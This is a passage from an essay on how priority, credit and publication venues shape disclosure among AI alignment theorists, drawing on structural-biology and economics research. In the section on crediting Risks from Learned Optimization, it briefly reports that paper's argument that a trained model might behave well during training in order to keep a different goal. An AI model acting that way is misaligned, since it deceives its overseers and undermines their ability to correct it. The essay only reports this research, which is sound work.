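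Being scooped also seems to affect scientists' later work. Over the next five years, scooped scientists' other papers received 20% fewer citations than the winners' did. The gap was 34% for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16% for more experienced ones. Scooped beginners were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences in that period. A system that rewards priority therefore puts much of its risk on beginners, who are also less likely than professors to have a secure salary.

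These figures come from a field where two teams often look for the same right answer. Hill and Stein contrast it with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may use such different methods and settings that the first doesn't scoop the second. Much alignment theory is like economics in this way. Two people trying to define when a system can trust its successor will probably produce different definitions, and readers may want both. A proof of an existing conjecture is more like a protein structure. Hill and Stein think repeating an experiment has some value that repeating pure mathematics may lack, so the penalty for coming second could be even larger for proofs.

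Alignment theory also has few researchers per problem, so most researchers may never be racing anyone to a result. This is hard to check because the field has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, where abandoned projects leave a dated record.

### What scientists expect to lose

The incentive to race depends on what researchers believe they will lose. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just completed a very promising project, then asked how likely they were to be scooped before publication and what would happen if a rival's paper came out in *Science*. The table compares their answers with the full data and with projects more like the imagined one, those in which a top journal was involved and the team lost soon after uploading.

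| | All projects | Most comparable projects | Scientists' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing if scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost if scooped | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough measure of how much a typical project stands to lose from the threat of being scooped. Scientists expect to lose about 16% of their citations (0.27 × 0.59), but the loss in the most comparable projects is about 1% (0.08 × 0.14). Only 9% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and those who worry most about rivals may have been more willing to answer. Respondents may also have had in mind kinds of overlap that don't show up in the repository. These problems would have to be severe to explain a gap this large.

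Exaggerated fears give researchers another reason to publish a finished structure quickly, but they have not made structural biologists open about unfinished work. About 80% of the respondents said they rarely or never circulate preprints. Historians of the field attribute its secrecy to projects that are expensive to carry out and easy to imitate afterwards. Producing a good crystal and a set of X-ray measurements may be most of the work but earn little credit without the structure, so Boyer and Heesen would expect researchers to hide this kind of step.

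Structural biology was less secretive when there were few crystallographers, and an honour system discouraged them from taking up a problem they knew a colleague was working on. The custom broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. Alignment theory may still be small enough for such a custom, but it would be harder to maintain among the dozens of new grant holders and employees that AISI and Resolution are bringing in.

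### Whether racing lowers quality

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after the first person to describe it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025) model this problem in *Race to the Bottom*. In their model, scientists who spend longer on a project produce better work but run a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. The most important projects offer the most credit and so attract the most rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush these projects more than others.

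Testing this requires a measure of quality that is separate from how interesting the result is. Structural biology has several, such as resolution, which describes how fine a detail the experiment can detect and cannot be manipulated by the researcher. Hill and Stein measured a project's importance by predicting its citations from facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists also finished them over two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle to about the bottom quarter.

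Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell with importance because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the proteins' complexity made little difference. They also compared most researchers with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about priority, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with over 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the results, quality should fall with importance just as steeply for both, but it fell more steeply for the other researchers, who had more to gain from being first. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein gave researchers from several fields project descriptions that randomly varied how much competition they should expect. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality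 checks.

Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality, but they nearly always need a new experiment. That costs about $120,000, which is more than it would have cost the first team to take more care. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since the repository opened in 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion after allowing for uncertainty about the price of an experiment.

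Mistakes in alignment theory should be easier to repair, because a reader who finds a gap in a proof can try to fill it without a laboratory. They may be harder to notice, though. A structural biologist can look up a structure's resolution, but a proof has no similar measure of quality, and a badly chosen definition can mislead people even when every theorem about it is correct. Alignment theorists have few rivals on each problem, so they should also feel less pressure to rush for credit. Some may hurry because they expect dangerous AI systems soon, and removing the reward for being first would not slow them down.

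A simulation study, *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, found a similar pattern among simulated scientists who choose how much data to collect. Rewarding priority led the population towards smaller samples and less reliable results. Making each study harder to start weakened the effect, as did giving more credit to those who came second. The journal *PLoS Biology* already does something like this second reform by considering papers that confirm a recently published result. The simulation also implies that faster journals could make research worse, since they reward people for hurrying. Theory doesn't depend on samples, but it is easy to start and a forum post takes minutes to publish, so if credit on a forum did go to whoever posted first, these conditions would favour haste.

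The structural-genomics groups are perhaps the closest parallel to an alignment nonprofit. They have public funding and a mission, and they deposit their protein structures despite having less interest in priority. This suggests that an employer can get results disclosed by making disclosure part of the job. MIRI also had a mission and salaried researchers, but in 2018 it told them to keep results private by default. The structural-genomics groups mostly don't write journal articles about their structures. The lack of an article matters less for a protein, whose entry follows a standard format, than for a theorem that a stranger must understand from the author's explanation.

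### Whether researchers would give up pay to publish

The priority rule encourages disclosure only among people who want recognition. One test of how much they want it is whether they will accept lower pay in return for being allowed to publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists could be misleading, because an excellent biologist may be offered both more money and more freedom than a mediocre one. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. Offers that gave a biologist more opportunity to take part in open science paid less, including among jobs outside universities. This pattern appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

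Averages hide wide differences in how much scientists value publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of extra pay, but among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. In *A taste for science?*, an earlier survey of over 400 doctoral students, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that those who preferred industry cared less about academic values and more about salary and access to resources. Employers that restrict publication may therefore attract many people who don't mind the restriction.

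Candidates who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society asked for the most money to give up publishing, while those who cared about money asked for less. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who had trained at leading universities, also asked for more. But they wanted higher pay even when the job allowed publishing, so an employer cannot count on openness to get the best researchers cheaply. These findings come from a survey, and people may choose differently when they have a real offer.

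For most scientists, recognition and a wish to help society are both reasons to publish. At MIRI these motives could conflict, because Soares thought some insights too dangerous to publish. Evidence that alignment theorists care deeply about society would therefore not show whether they want to publish. Researchers would need to survey them separately about results they considered safe to release. Theorists' choices among job offers would also be informative, if some have had several offers that differed in how much they could publish.

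*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models how a company and its scientists bargain over whether a finding is kept secret, patented, published, or both patented and published. Company scientists publish most in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. This is puzzling because, if scientists accept lower pay in return for publishing, companies with little patent protection should be especially willing to let them, since they could save on wages and have no patents to lose. In the model, stronger patents can lead to more openness because competitors who read a paper still can't freely copy a patented product, which can make publication safer for the company.

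Patents can do little to make alignment theory more open because they generally don't cover theorems. If a company expected a theorem to give it a commercial advantage, a scientist would have to value publishing it more than the company valued that advantage. The company would lose little by releasing a theorem with no commercial value, apart from the time needed to write it up. Patents would not have solved MIRI's problem either, because a patent must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

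### Whether access to earlier results helps later work

Disclosure is valuable largely because other people can build on the result. In the life sciences, a paper may not be enough, since the next laboratory may need the same cells or microbes. Biological resource centres keep such materials, check that they are correctly identified, and supply them to other researchers. Scientists might build more on materials held in these centres just because the centres acquire the most important ones. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, tried to separate this selection from the effect of the centres themselves.

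Furman and Stern studied materials that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise, and compared the change in later research with the change for materials that had not moved. In an invented example, papers using one material rise from 10 to 16 a year after it moves to a centre, while papers using a similar material that stays put rise from 10 to 12. The second material's rise suggests that the first would have gained 2 papers anyway, so the move accounts for the other 4. This method works only if the two materials would otherwise have followed the same trend. Furman and Stern concluded that effective institutions increase the influence of individual discoveries on later research. Stern told MIT News that access to research materials makes the next generation of results cheaper to produce and more precise.

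The centres both certify and distribute materials such as cells, so their overall effect doesn't tell us which of these matters more to biologists. Alignment theory has less to gain from a similar institution if the benefit comes mainly from distribution, because theorems don't need to be shipped and anyone with an internet connection can read a forum post. If the benefit comes mainly from certification, alignment theorists might gain a lot from a collection of definitions and lemmas that competent people had verified.

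Evidence from the Protein Data Bank suggests that teams that lose a race can use the winner's result, if they have access to it, and turn some of their own work into a different contribution. Researchers can use a known structure as a template for interpreting data on a similar protein. Hill and Stein compared losing teams that could see the winner's structure before finishing their own with losing teams that could not. Those that could see it were about 8 percentage points more likely to use the template method. They also took 1.4 years longer on average, included more structures in their papers, and more often wrote about what the protein does. They still received 28% fewer citations than the winners, and those that carried on after learning they had lost were probably unusually determined. An alignment theorist who loses a race could likewise extend the winning theorem, if the winner has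 published enough of the proof to work from.

Access can also depend on permission. Gans and colleagues cite the 1980s backlash against the patent on the Oncomouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer, as a sign that academic scientists resist restrictions on using published research. Anyone who understands a published theorem can use it in another proof without permission, so the main obstacles in alignment theory are missing proofs, poor explanations and unreleased results.

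Structural biologists could get credit for a paper without depositing the detailed coordinates of their structures in the Protein Data Bank, and they had little to gain by giving those coordinates to competitors. To get more deposits, the repository asked for contributions, publicly coaxed researchers and even held prize draws. Most journals began requiring deposits in the early 1990s, and in 1998 *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals adopted a policy of releasing the data at the same time as the paper. The journals could insist on this because biologists needed to publish in them to get credit. When an alignment theorist announces a result on a forum without the full proof, readers can ask for it, but no editor has to approve the announcement.

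## Whether a forum post can establish and reward priority

A result announced on a forum may bring its author less credit than a paper would. How much less depends on four things that a working priority system provides: a dated public record of each result, agreement among researchers on whose result it is, certification by competent reviewers that the work is sound and worth reading, and a way for recognition to lead to a salary, a grant or a job. The last is needed because few people can live on recognition alone.

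A researcher can have some of these without the others. Galileo's anagram and a confidential upload to the Protein Data Bank each establish a date, but neither is enough to get someone a job. Payment is the hardest to get on its own, because funders who can't follow the mathematics rely on other people's judgement of it, as Renaissance princes did.

### What the date on a post proves

Every post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum is public and dated. Comments are dated too, which makes the record harder to falsify, because if an author quietly rewrites a post, the replies to the old version remain. Many people are open about their corrections. In January 2023, a commenter on a post about neural networks added a dated note withdrawing the argument and left the original text below it.

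A theorem can need a stricter record than the date on a post. Suppose that Ann posts a proof with a gap in March, Ben posts a complete proof in June, and Ann repairs hers in July. If only the repaired text survives, Ann seems to have been three months ahead of Ben when she was a month behind. arXiv avoids this problem by keeping every version, and it has arranged for two outside services to preserve its collection. For most disputes, though, the date on a post would be enough. Few priority claims in alignment theory depend on a gap of weeks, and a careful author can save a copy of the page in a public web archive.

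### Who can post on arXiv

An author who wants a more secure record can put the same work on arXiv, where Google Scholar, a search engine that counts citations, will find it. This takes an established researcher minutes. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv told forum authors in 2022 that he had never had a problem or a delay.

Newcomers to arXiv need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. A university e-mail address used to exempt them, but Library Learning Space (2026) reports that arXiv ended this exemption for first-time submitters in January 2026 because fraudulent papers were increasing. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, automatic endorsement now requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper that the author has claimed. The change mostly affects beginners at universities, since independent researchers without an institutional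 address never had the exemption. Alignment researchers with papers on arXiv have also offered to endorse others, so a theorist they know should be able to find an endorser.

Moderation is a bigger obstacle for conceptual work. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. Authors must supply proof of this, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. Much alignment theory argues for a view, as position papers do, so a moderator with little time may mistake a precise conceptual argument that would suit the Alignment Journal for an opinion about AI. If the moderator classifies it as a position paper, it has to get through peer review before arXiv will post and date it, and the preprint loses its main advantage over a journal, which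 is speed.

arXiv did not aim these rules at alignment researchers. It received about 10 submissions a month at first and now receives about 24,000, according to its *Spinout FAQ*, which explains why it is leaving Cornell University to become an independent organisation. Nearly 30 staff keep it running, and volunteers do much of the moderating. Many of the new submissions contain text that a language model wrote. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a year's suspension if they submit such text without checking it, for example with references to papers that don't exist. Moderators under this pressure have good reason to rely on signs such as layout, tone and affiliation, which forum authors often get wrong.

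Forum authors have had mixed results with arXiv. David Manheim, who had no affiliation, posted several papers there without trouble, including one he later considered poorly researched. Steven Byrnes turned a long series of posts about brain-like AI into a single document, which arXiv rejected without saying why. He wondered whether the moderators disliked its layout, its casual tone and funny pictures, or its mix of disciplines with little mathematics. He put it on OSF, another public repository, instead. An author rejected by arXiv can therefore still get a dated, archived copy, though fewer researchers in the field will probably see it.

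### The analysis that arXiv rejected twice

The best-documented case began in August 2022, when Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Tom Lieberum had also worked on it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms trained networks use, so the post is more experimental than most alignment theory, but its history shows what a forum and a preprint server each did for the same result.

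Grokking is a puzzling pattern in which some small networks memorise their training examples long before they can handle new ones. Nanda trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, and showed them 30% of the possible pairs. The networks soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when they began to get nearly all of them right. Nanda found that the networks had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle, add the angles using trigonometric identities, and read off the answer. This works because adding 113 leaves the remainder unchanged, just as a full turn leaves the position on the circle unchanged.

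Nanda's post impressed readers of the forum, and one called it among the most significant alignment work of recent years. Another user argued that many alignment posts belonged on arXiv and that submitting one could take less than an hour, so Nanda printed his post to a PDF and submitted it. The moderators rejected it as a "blog post", a type of content they did not accept. Other researchers in the discussion thought the content was clearly suitable and blamed the format. Nanda paid someone to typeset the post in LaTeX, the software most mathematicians use, but arXiv rejected it again, this time without giving a reason, and he gave up for the time being.

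The work appeared on arXiv on 12 January 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper explained the algorithm more carefully than the forum post had and tested it in more ways. Removing the few frequencies that the network appeared to use reduced its performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. The paper also showed that the network builds up the general method gradually, well before its answers suddenly improve. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which ranked it in the top 25% of accepted papers.

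It is hard to tell why arXiv accepted the new version. It was better written and had more experiments, the structure of a conference paper, and a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley. Any of these might have helped, or a different moderator might have read it. The first two rejections show that arXiv can refuse a result that specialists soon rank highly, so its refusals are weak evidence about a forum post's quality.

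For those five months the forum post was the main public record of Nanda's priority. Nobody else published the same algorithm in the meantime, so the case does not show whether academics would have credited an August post over, say, a rival's October preprint. The paper also improved the record by setting out who had done what, in much more detail than a forum byline usually gives. Nanda reverse-engineered the network. Lieberum had built a simple version of the problem and noticed the periodic patterns inside it, and Lawrence Chan did much of the writing and checked other networks. The paper also lists contributions by Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt.

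### Whose result other researchers think it is

On the forums, authors credit each other mainly by linking to earlier posts, and readers can see which posts link to the one they are reading. This worked well for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published both as a preprint and as a series of five forum posts, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training a model is a search for settings that score well on some objective. Hubinger and his colleagues asked what happens if the trained model also carries out a search, possibly with a different objective, and called this "mesa-optimization". Using the term implicitly credits the people who coined it, whether or not the writer intends to.

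More than a year later, one of Hubinger's collaborators reviewed the series for LessWrong. He found only 8 citations on Google Scholar, but 62 Alignment Forum posts outside the series linked to it. A link takes less thought than a citation in a paper, and the count included some duplicates, so the gap between the two numbers exaggerates how much the citations understated the work's influence. But a hiring committee that looked only at Google Scholar would have missed most of its early influence. The reviewer thought it had few citations because the people it influenced seldom wrote papers.

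Machine learning researchers already knew that a trained system may generalise in the wrong way, and some alignment researchers had connected this with their own concerns before 2019. The reviewer credited the authors specifically with explaining the connection publicly and readably, and with making the first full argument, to his knowledge, that a model might behave well in training in order to keep a different goal. This is the priority rule as Dasgupta and David described it, since people who had understood the danger privately got no credit. Another researcher nominated the series for the same review even though he thought its framework too narrow and some of its effects on the field harmful, so forum readers can evidently agree about who made an argument while disagreeing about whether it is right.

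Academic papers that discuss the idea generally cite the preprint, as Lauro Langosco and colleagues did in a 2022 conference paper about systems that learn the wrong goal. The usual citation, "Hubinger et al.", adds to a habit of treating the work as mainly Hubinger's. He has repeatedly said that the authors contributed equally and that the order of their names means nothing. So the preprint made the group's priority easy to recognise outside the forum, but most of the recognition went to Hubinger.

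Machine learning researchers sometimes cite web pages. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their grokking paper "draws heavily" on two articles from a website run by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and they also cited two posts on personal blogs. They did not cite the forum post from which their paper grew. Nobody lost credit, since the paper replaced the post, but a historian who relied on the reference list would date the discovery five months too late. The omission also suggests that citing a web page is a matter of choice and habit, since no rule stopped them from citing the post.

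The forums have not made it easy to cite posts. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, pointed out that MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, generates a reference for each page and that LessWrong did not. Nanda replied that this would help only slightly unless Google Scholar also indexed posts and counted citations to them. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that he had got his own website into Google Scholar by adding a few hidden tags for the title, author and date. If he is right, the technical problem is small. Some time later, in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer was still asking for a citation tool, and partly blamed the lack of one for the neglect of forum research in policy reports.

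That diagnosis is one reader's impression, but a former research consultant described a similar problem. When summarising evidence for governments and companies, the consultant almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and similar databases did not list. Researchers who compiled a bibliography of AI safety around 2020 also had trouble with posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and related forums, which made up 161 of their 358 web items. They had chosen the posts fairly haphazardly, and because posts had no citation counts, they suggested using votes and comments to find the notable ones.

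Some scholars would hesitate to cite a forum even if the software were perfect. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, someone writing a dissertation asked how to justify using LessWrong articles at all. A reply suggested treating some posts like unrefereed papers and others like news reports or primary sources. This is sensible advice, but the student must still judge each post, whereas with a journal article they could rely partly on the journal's reputation. However, a sceptic in the discussion about arXiv noted that an ordinary web search for a topic in AI safety already brings up LessWrong first, so how easily readers find a post depends on where they usually look.

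### Whether other people take forum ideas

Some forum authors worry that an academic could read an idea in a post, develop it a little, and publish the whole thing as new. One person gave this as a reason to use arXiv, but was not sure it was true. Another said more confidently that academic prestige leaves people who only write on LessWrong vulnerable to theft. Neither gave an example. The worry is reasonable, since academics who never read the forum might not notice the theft, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen an idea.

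Forum posts have sometimes earned their authors credit. Scott Garrabrant wrote a post classifying the ways a measure can stop working once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Manheim, who had written about the same subject, thought the post should become a paper. He did much of the additional work, and the two became co-authors. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. Manheim later encouraged Issa Rice to turn a forum post into a paper in the same way. Researchers at MIRI likewise credit updateless decision theory to a 2009 post by Wei Dai. These people all belonged to the same community, where taking an idea without credit would have been embarrassing, so the cases provide little evidence of how strangers behave.

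A forum author is more likely to lose credit to someone who never saw the post. An academic who searches only Google Scholar may reinvent an idea from a forum, publish it in good faith, and become the person others cite. Hill and Stein's findings on reputation suggest that this would be hard to reverse if the academic were famous and the forum author were not. The forum author could use the date on the post to prove who was first, but by then other researchers may be in the habit of citing the later paper.

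### Priority without a journal

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture shows that a mathematician can get full credit for a result without publishing it in a journal. Perelman posted three papers on arXiv between November 2002 and July 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. They were terse, and several groups of mathematicians spent years writing out the arguments in full. In 2006 Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a long article that they first presented as a complete proof of the conjecture. Other mathematicians objected that this took credit away from Perelman, and Cao and Zhu revised the article's title to name Hamilton and Perelman. Perelman turned down the Fields Medal that year and a $1 million prize in 2010.

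arXiv supplied only the date. Mathematicians did the rest because the conjecture was famous, its statement left no doubt about what would count as a proof, and Perelman already had a reputation for solving hard problems. Experts were therefore willing to spend years on his papers, and when a dispute arose, plenty of people understood the work well enough to defend him. An unknown author who posted an equally terse proof of an obscure theorem could expect none of this.

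Alignment theory has few problems like the Poincaré conjecture. ARC's matching sampling principle is perhaps the closest, since people discuss the conjecture by name and a proof would attract attention, but its exact statement has been changing along with ARC's research. Many other contributions are new definitions or clearer ways to think about a problem, and nobody can say in advance what would count as success. Perelman's example should therefore be more encouraging to theorists who can prove something many people already want to know than to those who contribute a new way of thinking.

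### What turns recognition into pay

A forum post can help its author's career, as Nanda's did. In a later review below *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he wrote that the work had been substantially good for his reputation and influence, and had helped him achieve other successes. He thought that peer review had made it "more legitimate-seeming, more citable, more respectable", but that academic publication accounted for less than half of its benefit to the field's growth, and that attention on Twitter mattered much more. The paper received over 100 citations in less than a year, although Nanda discounted many of them as routine mentions that interpretability research exists.

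By February 2023, when Filan (2023) published a long interview with him, Nanda was moving to the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that the post got him the job, because DeepMind would probably have known about him anyway. He had a Cambridge degree, had worked with one of the founders of the field, and had co-authored well-known papers. In *Interlude*, a note on his website, he mentioned that he had left Anthropic only a few months before. A beginner who wrote the same post without that background would provide better evidence.

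Some people have earned a living from alignment research with hardly any academic papers. Byrnes wrote in early 2023 that he had worked on alignment full time for two years without producing a peer-reviewed paper on it. He posted his work online, talked to neuroscientists, and believed that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time writing for journals. Manheim replied that Byrnes had a doctorate and was unusually good at approaching people, and that researchers early in their careers find it hard to be taken seriously without a more conventional record. Both could be right, because a forum author can replace publications with personal contact, but this favours people who are already confident and qualified.

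Employers seem to want evidence that they can judge for themselves. ARC, for example, relies mainly on trial visits, where it can watch candidates think. This helps people whose best work is on a forum, because they can explain it in person, but even a brilliant post may lead only to a trial. Nanda also used his post to recruit. He listed follow-up projects, said he wanted to hire a research assistant, and invited readers who found the projects exciting to get in touch.

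Funders have been less demanding about publications than universities are. An academic who urged nonprofit researchers to publish in machine learning venues heard that they were too busy and could already talk to the people they needed. He concluded that their grants should depend on producing work that outsiders could read, which implies that they did not at the time. Another commenter objected that thousands of academics already work under that requirement, and that it was unclear what a dozen more would add. The exchange suggests that some theorists could keep their salaries without publicly establishing priority, so credit would give them little reason to post their work.

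Karma brings attention and influence on the forum but is much less useful outside it. Manheim guessed that arXiv moderators would probably accept an alignment post with more than 100 upvotes on LessWrong, but Nanda reported his rejections in the same discussion. A funder who wants to know who proved what first also can't rely on karma, because voters can give more points to a clear summary of somebody else's theorem than to the theorem itself, and a later post may collect more points than the one that introduced the idea.

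### The comparison with open-source software

Open-source programmers show that reputation from unpaid public work can lead to money without journals. In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why thousands of skilled programmers wrote software that anyone could use for free. They argued that programmers did so partly for enjoyment and to fix their own problems, but also because good public code signals ability to future employers and investors. This incentive is stronger when the relevant people can see the work, when its quality depends on effort, and when it reveals a lot about the programmer's talent. Open-source projects do well on all three because outsiders can see who wrote each piece of code and how well it solves the problem.

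The kind of recognition also matters. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues found that contributors to Apache, a widely used web server, earned more in their jobs if the project had promoted them to higher ranks. Contributing more did not have the same effect. Employers could learn something from a rank because experienced programmers had decided who deserved it. For the same reason, they may learn more from someone's membership of the Alignment Forum, which requires approval, than from a karma score, although the forum has no system of promotions like Apache's.

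Theory is a weaker signal to employers than code because it is harder to assess. An employer can see whether a program runs, and thousands of users may report its faults, but a new definition of agency has to be understood before it can be judged. Nanda's grokking analysis was closer to software because he published a notebook of code with it, so readers could rerun his experiments and see the patterns. Someone with a purely conceptual argument would have had to persuade readers to follow every step.

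Programmers also have many more possible employers. In the 2010s, a theorist whom MIRI and ARC did not want had few other places to go, however good their posts were. Resolution's plans and AISI's 60 grants should make forum reputations more valuable, much as competition between Renaissance courts raised the value of a scholar's fame. But new funders who don't read the forums may look for papers and degrees instead, because they know how to assess those.

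### How a partial reward affects sharing

A forum post gives a result a usable date, which arXiv can strengthen if its moderators accept the work. Forum readers agree fairly reliably about who deserves credit, but that agreement weakens outside the forum when a result has no preprint. Posting does not certify a result, because nobody competent has to check a post before it appears. A post can lead to pay, but the link is weak and depends heavily on personal contact, earlier credentials, and how easily an employer can inspect the work.

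The effect on disclosure depends on where the field puts its finished results. In the earlier example with two equal researchers, a careful researcher who cared only about credit would share the first step if it earned more than half as much credit as the second. Suppose the first step earns 0.8 times as much as the second when both appear as papers, and a forum post earns half the credit of a paper. If both steps appear on the forum, each earns half as much as before, so the ratio between them is still 0.8 and sharing the first step is still the better choice.

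If the first step appears on the forum and the second becomes a paper, the first is worth only 0.4 times as much as the second (0.5 × 0.8). The researcher now does better to withhold the first step and publish everything at the end. A journal that rewards finished theorems could therefore make theorists more secretive about intermediate results, unless its papers also cite the posts they build on.

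## Incentives to publish and to write results up fully

Publishing a result involves two tasks. Disclosure means making the result public in any form, including a forum post. A write-up puts a disclosed result into a form that a stranger can check, cite and build on. A rough argument may take a day to post and months to turn into a paper. If credit is what gets scientists to publish, as Dasgupta and David argued, we should expect alignment theorists to publish too little, because a forum post earns them less credit than a paper earns an academic. Since posting takes much less work than a write-up, weak rewards could leave the field with many public ideas but few that outsiders can use.

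The earlier example of two rival researchers left out this difference because sharing a step took them no time. Researchers on a forum also have an option between sharing a result fully and hiding it. They can post it quickly, in terms that only their colleagues understand, and go back to work.

### The cost of talking in public

Even a forum post takes effort to write. Rohin Shah, who wrote a series of posts on how AI systems might learn human values, once said that the effort of public discussion discouraged him from using LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. When he and another researcher moved a disagreement from public comments to private messages, he estimated that they understood each other about five times faster. He only had to explain the claims the other researcher disputed, whereas in public he felt he had to justify his claims in some depth.

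Shah also felt obliged to answer critics whose assumptions he didn't share, even when he expected to learn nothing from them. Voters seemed to him to favour an outlook roughly like MIRI's. He had written the earlier posts in his series partly to prepare readers who held that outlook, and most of those posts got more votes than the last part, which set out his own view. This is one author's impression of his own scores, but it suggests that karma can discourage disclosure as well as reward it.

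Shah posted a summary of the private conversation afterwards so other people could learn from it. The messages alone would not have helped them much, since he doubted that even he would understand them two months later. Results discussed in private can therefore still reach other people if somebody makes the effort to explain them.

### An argument about papers

David Krueger, a computer scientist who worked on alignment at a university, urged nonprofit researchers to publish in machine learning venues. He called his 2023 account of these conversations stylised, so it is better evidence of his views than of theirs. In it, the researchers agreed that people they did not know might have useful expertise, but said they did not know how to write such papers and did not want to learn. Krueger concluded that they lacked an incentive, and that funders could create one by making grants depend on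 "legible outputs".

He also suggested, cynically as he put it, that not publishing is "a really good way to create a moat around your research". Anyone interested in the topic has to approach the researcher, and nobody more skilled finds mistakes or does the work better. This is almost the reverse of the priority rule, under which researchers protect their claim to a result by publishing it. One reader objected that a forum post has no moat, because anyone can follow a link to it, whereas many journals charge for access. That is a good reply about whether work is public, but newcomers still need the author if a post relies on ideas the author has explained only in conversation.

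Krueger denied accusing anyone of avoiding publication in order to escape competition. He argued that researchers who don't publish avoid competition whatever their reasons, and that more competition would push them to write clearly. Another participant offered two simpler explanations. Papers might not be worth the time, or researchers might find them so tedious that they exaggerate the effort involved. Tedium seems more likely than a wish to avoid competition, since most people in the field have few rivals to fear.

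Steven Byrnes, the forum author who had worked on alignment for two years without a peer-reviewed paper, doubted that nearly everyone was making the same mistake. He divided a researcher's work into figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about existential risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He thought that getting results into conferences would cut the first two activities by half or more for some people, especially if it changed which problems they chose. He compared these researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving their models with other specialists, in their own jargon. Other people enjoy writing popular accounts, and in alignment he expected academics such as Krueger to bring good ideas to the wider field.

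David Manheim, who writes for both forums and journals, replied that this was the wrong calculation. "Publication is a public good, where most of the benefit accrues to others," he wrote, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. Economists make the same argument about why markets underpay for theorems, but here it applies to explaining a result instead of discovering it.

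Byrnes answered that researchers get grants, jobs and status for visible signs of progress, so they have reason to neglect progress itself. Academics complain that their colleagues chase fashionable topics, exaggerate how original their results are, and split one finding among several papers. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, 2025) describes a system that often rewards prestigious publications, citation counts and similar metrics. Manheim agreed that people put too much effort into looking productive. But he thought forum authors could easily persuade themselves that they were making progress when a referee would quickly have shown that their work was incomplete or repeated work they had not read.

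The two disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought it was often a good choice to put a paper on arXiv without sending it to a journal, because this brings many of the benefits for much less effort. Manheim also thought forum authors explained their work too poorly even to each other, and argued that clearer posts would take far less extra effort to turn into papers. Byrnes's objection is convincing against requiring everyone to publish at conferences, but not against writing clearer posts.

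Some readers from outside the field supported Manheim's complaint. One commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning, some of whom assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, while others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to call it wrong. A machine learning researcher who disliked academic writing said they found LessWrong research even harder to follow. A former neuroscientist, by contrast, thought other sciences should copy the Alignment Forum, where discussion starts without waiting for referees. These readers chose to comment, so their comments are not evidence of how common either experience is.

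### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

Manheim had better evidence than most participants, because he had already helped turn several forum projects into papers. The best known is the Goodhart's law paper, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) published as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Scott Garrabrant had distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail when people aim at it, and citation counts can illustrate all of them:

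- Regressional: a funder who picks the most-cited papers also picks the luckiest ones.
- Extremal: citations may track quality among ordinary papers but not among the few with thousands of citations.
- Causal: good papers may attract citations, but citing a bad paper more often does not improve it.
- Adversarial: researchers who know that funders count citations can agree to cite each other.

Byrnes's objection to legible outputs is an example of Goodhart's law, since a funder who rewards signs of progress may get more of those signs without more progress.

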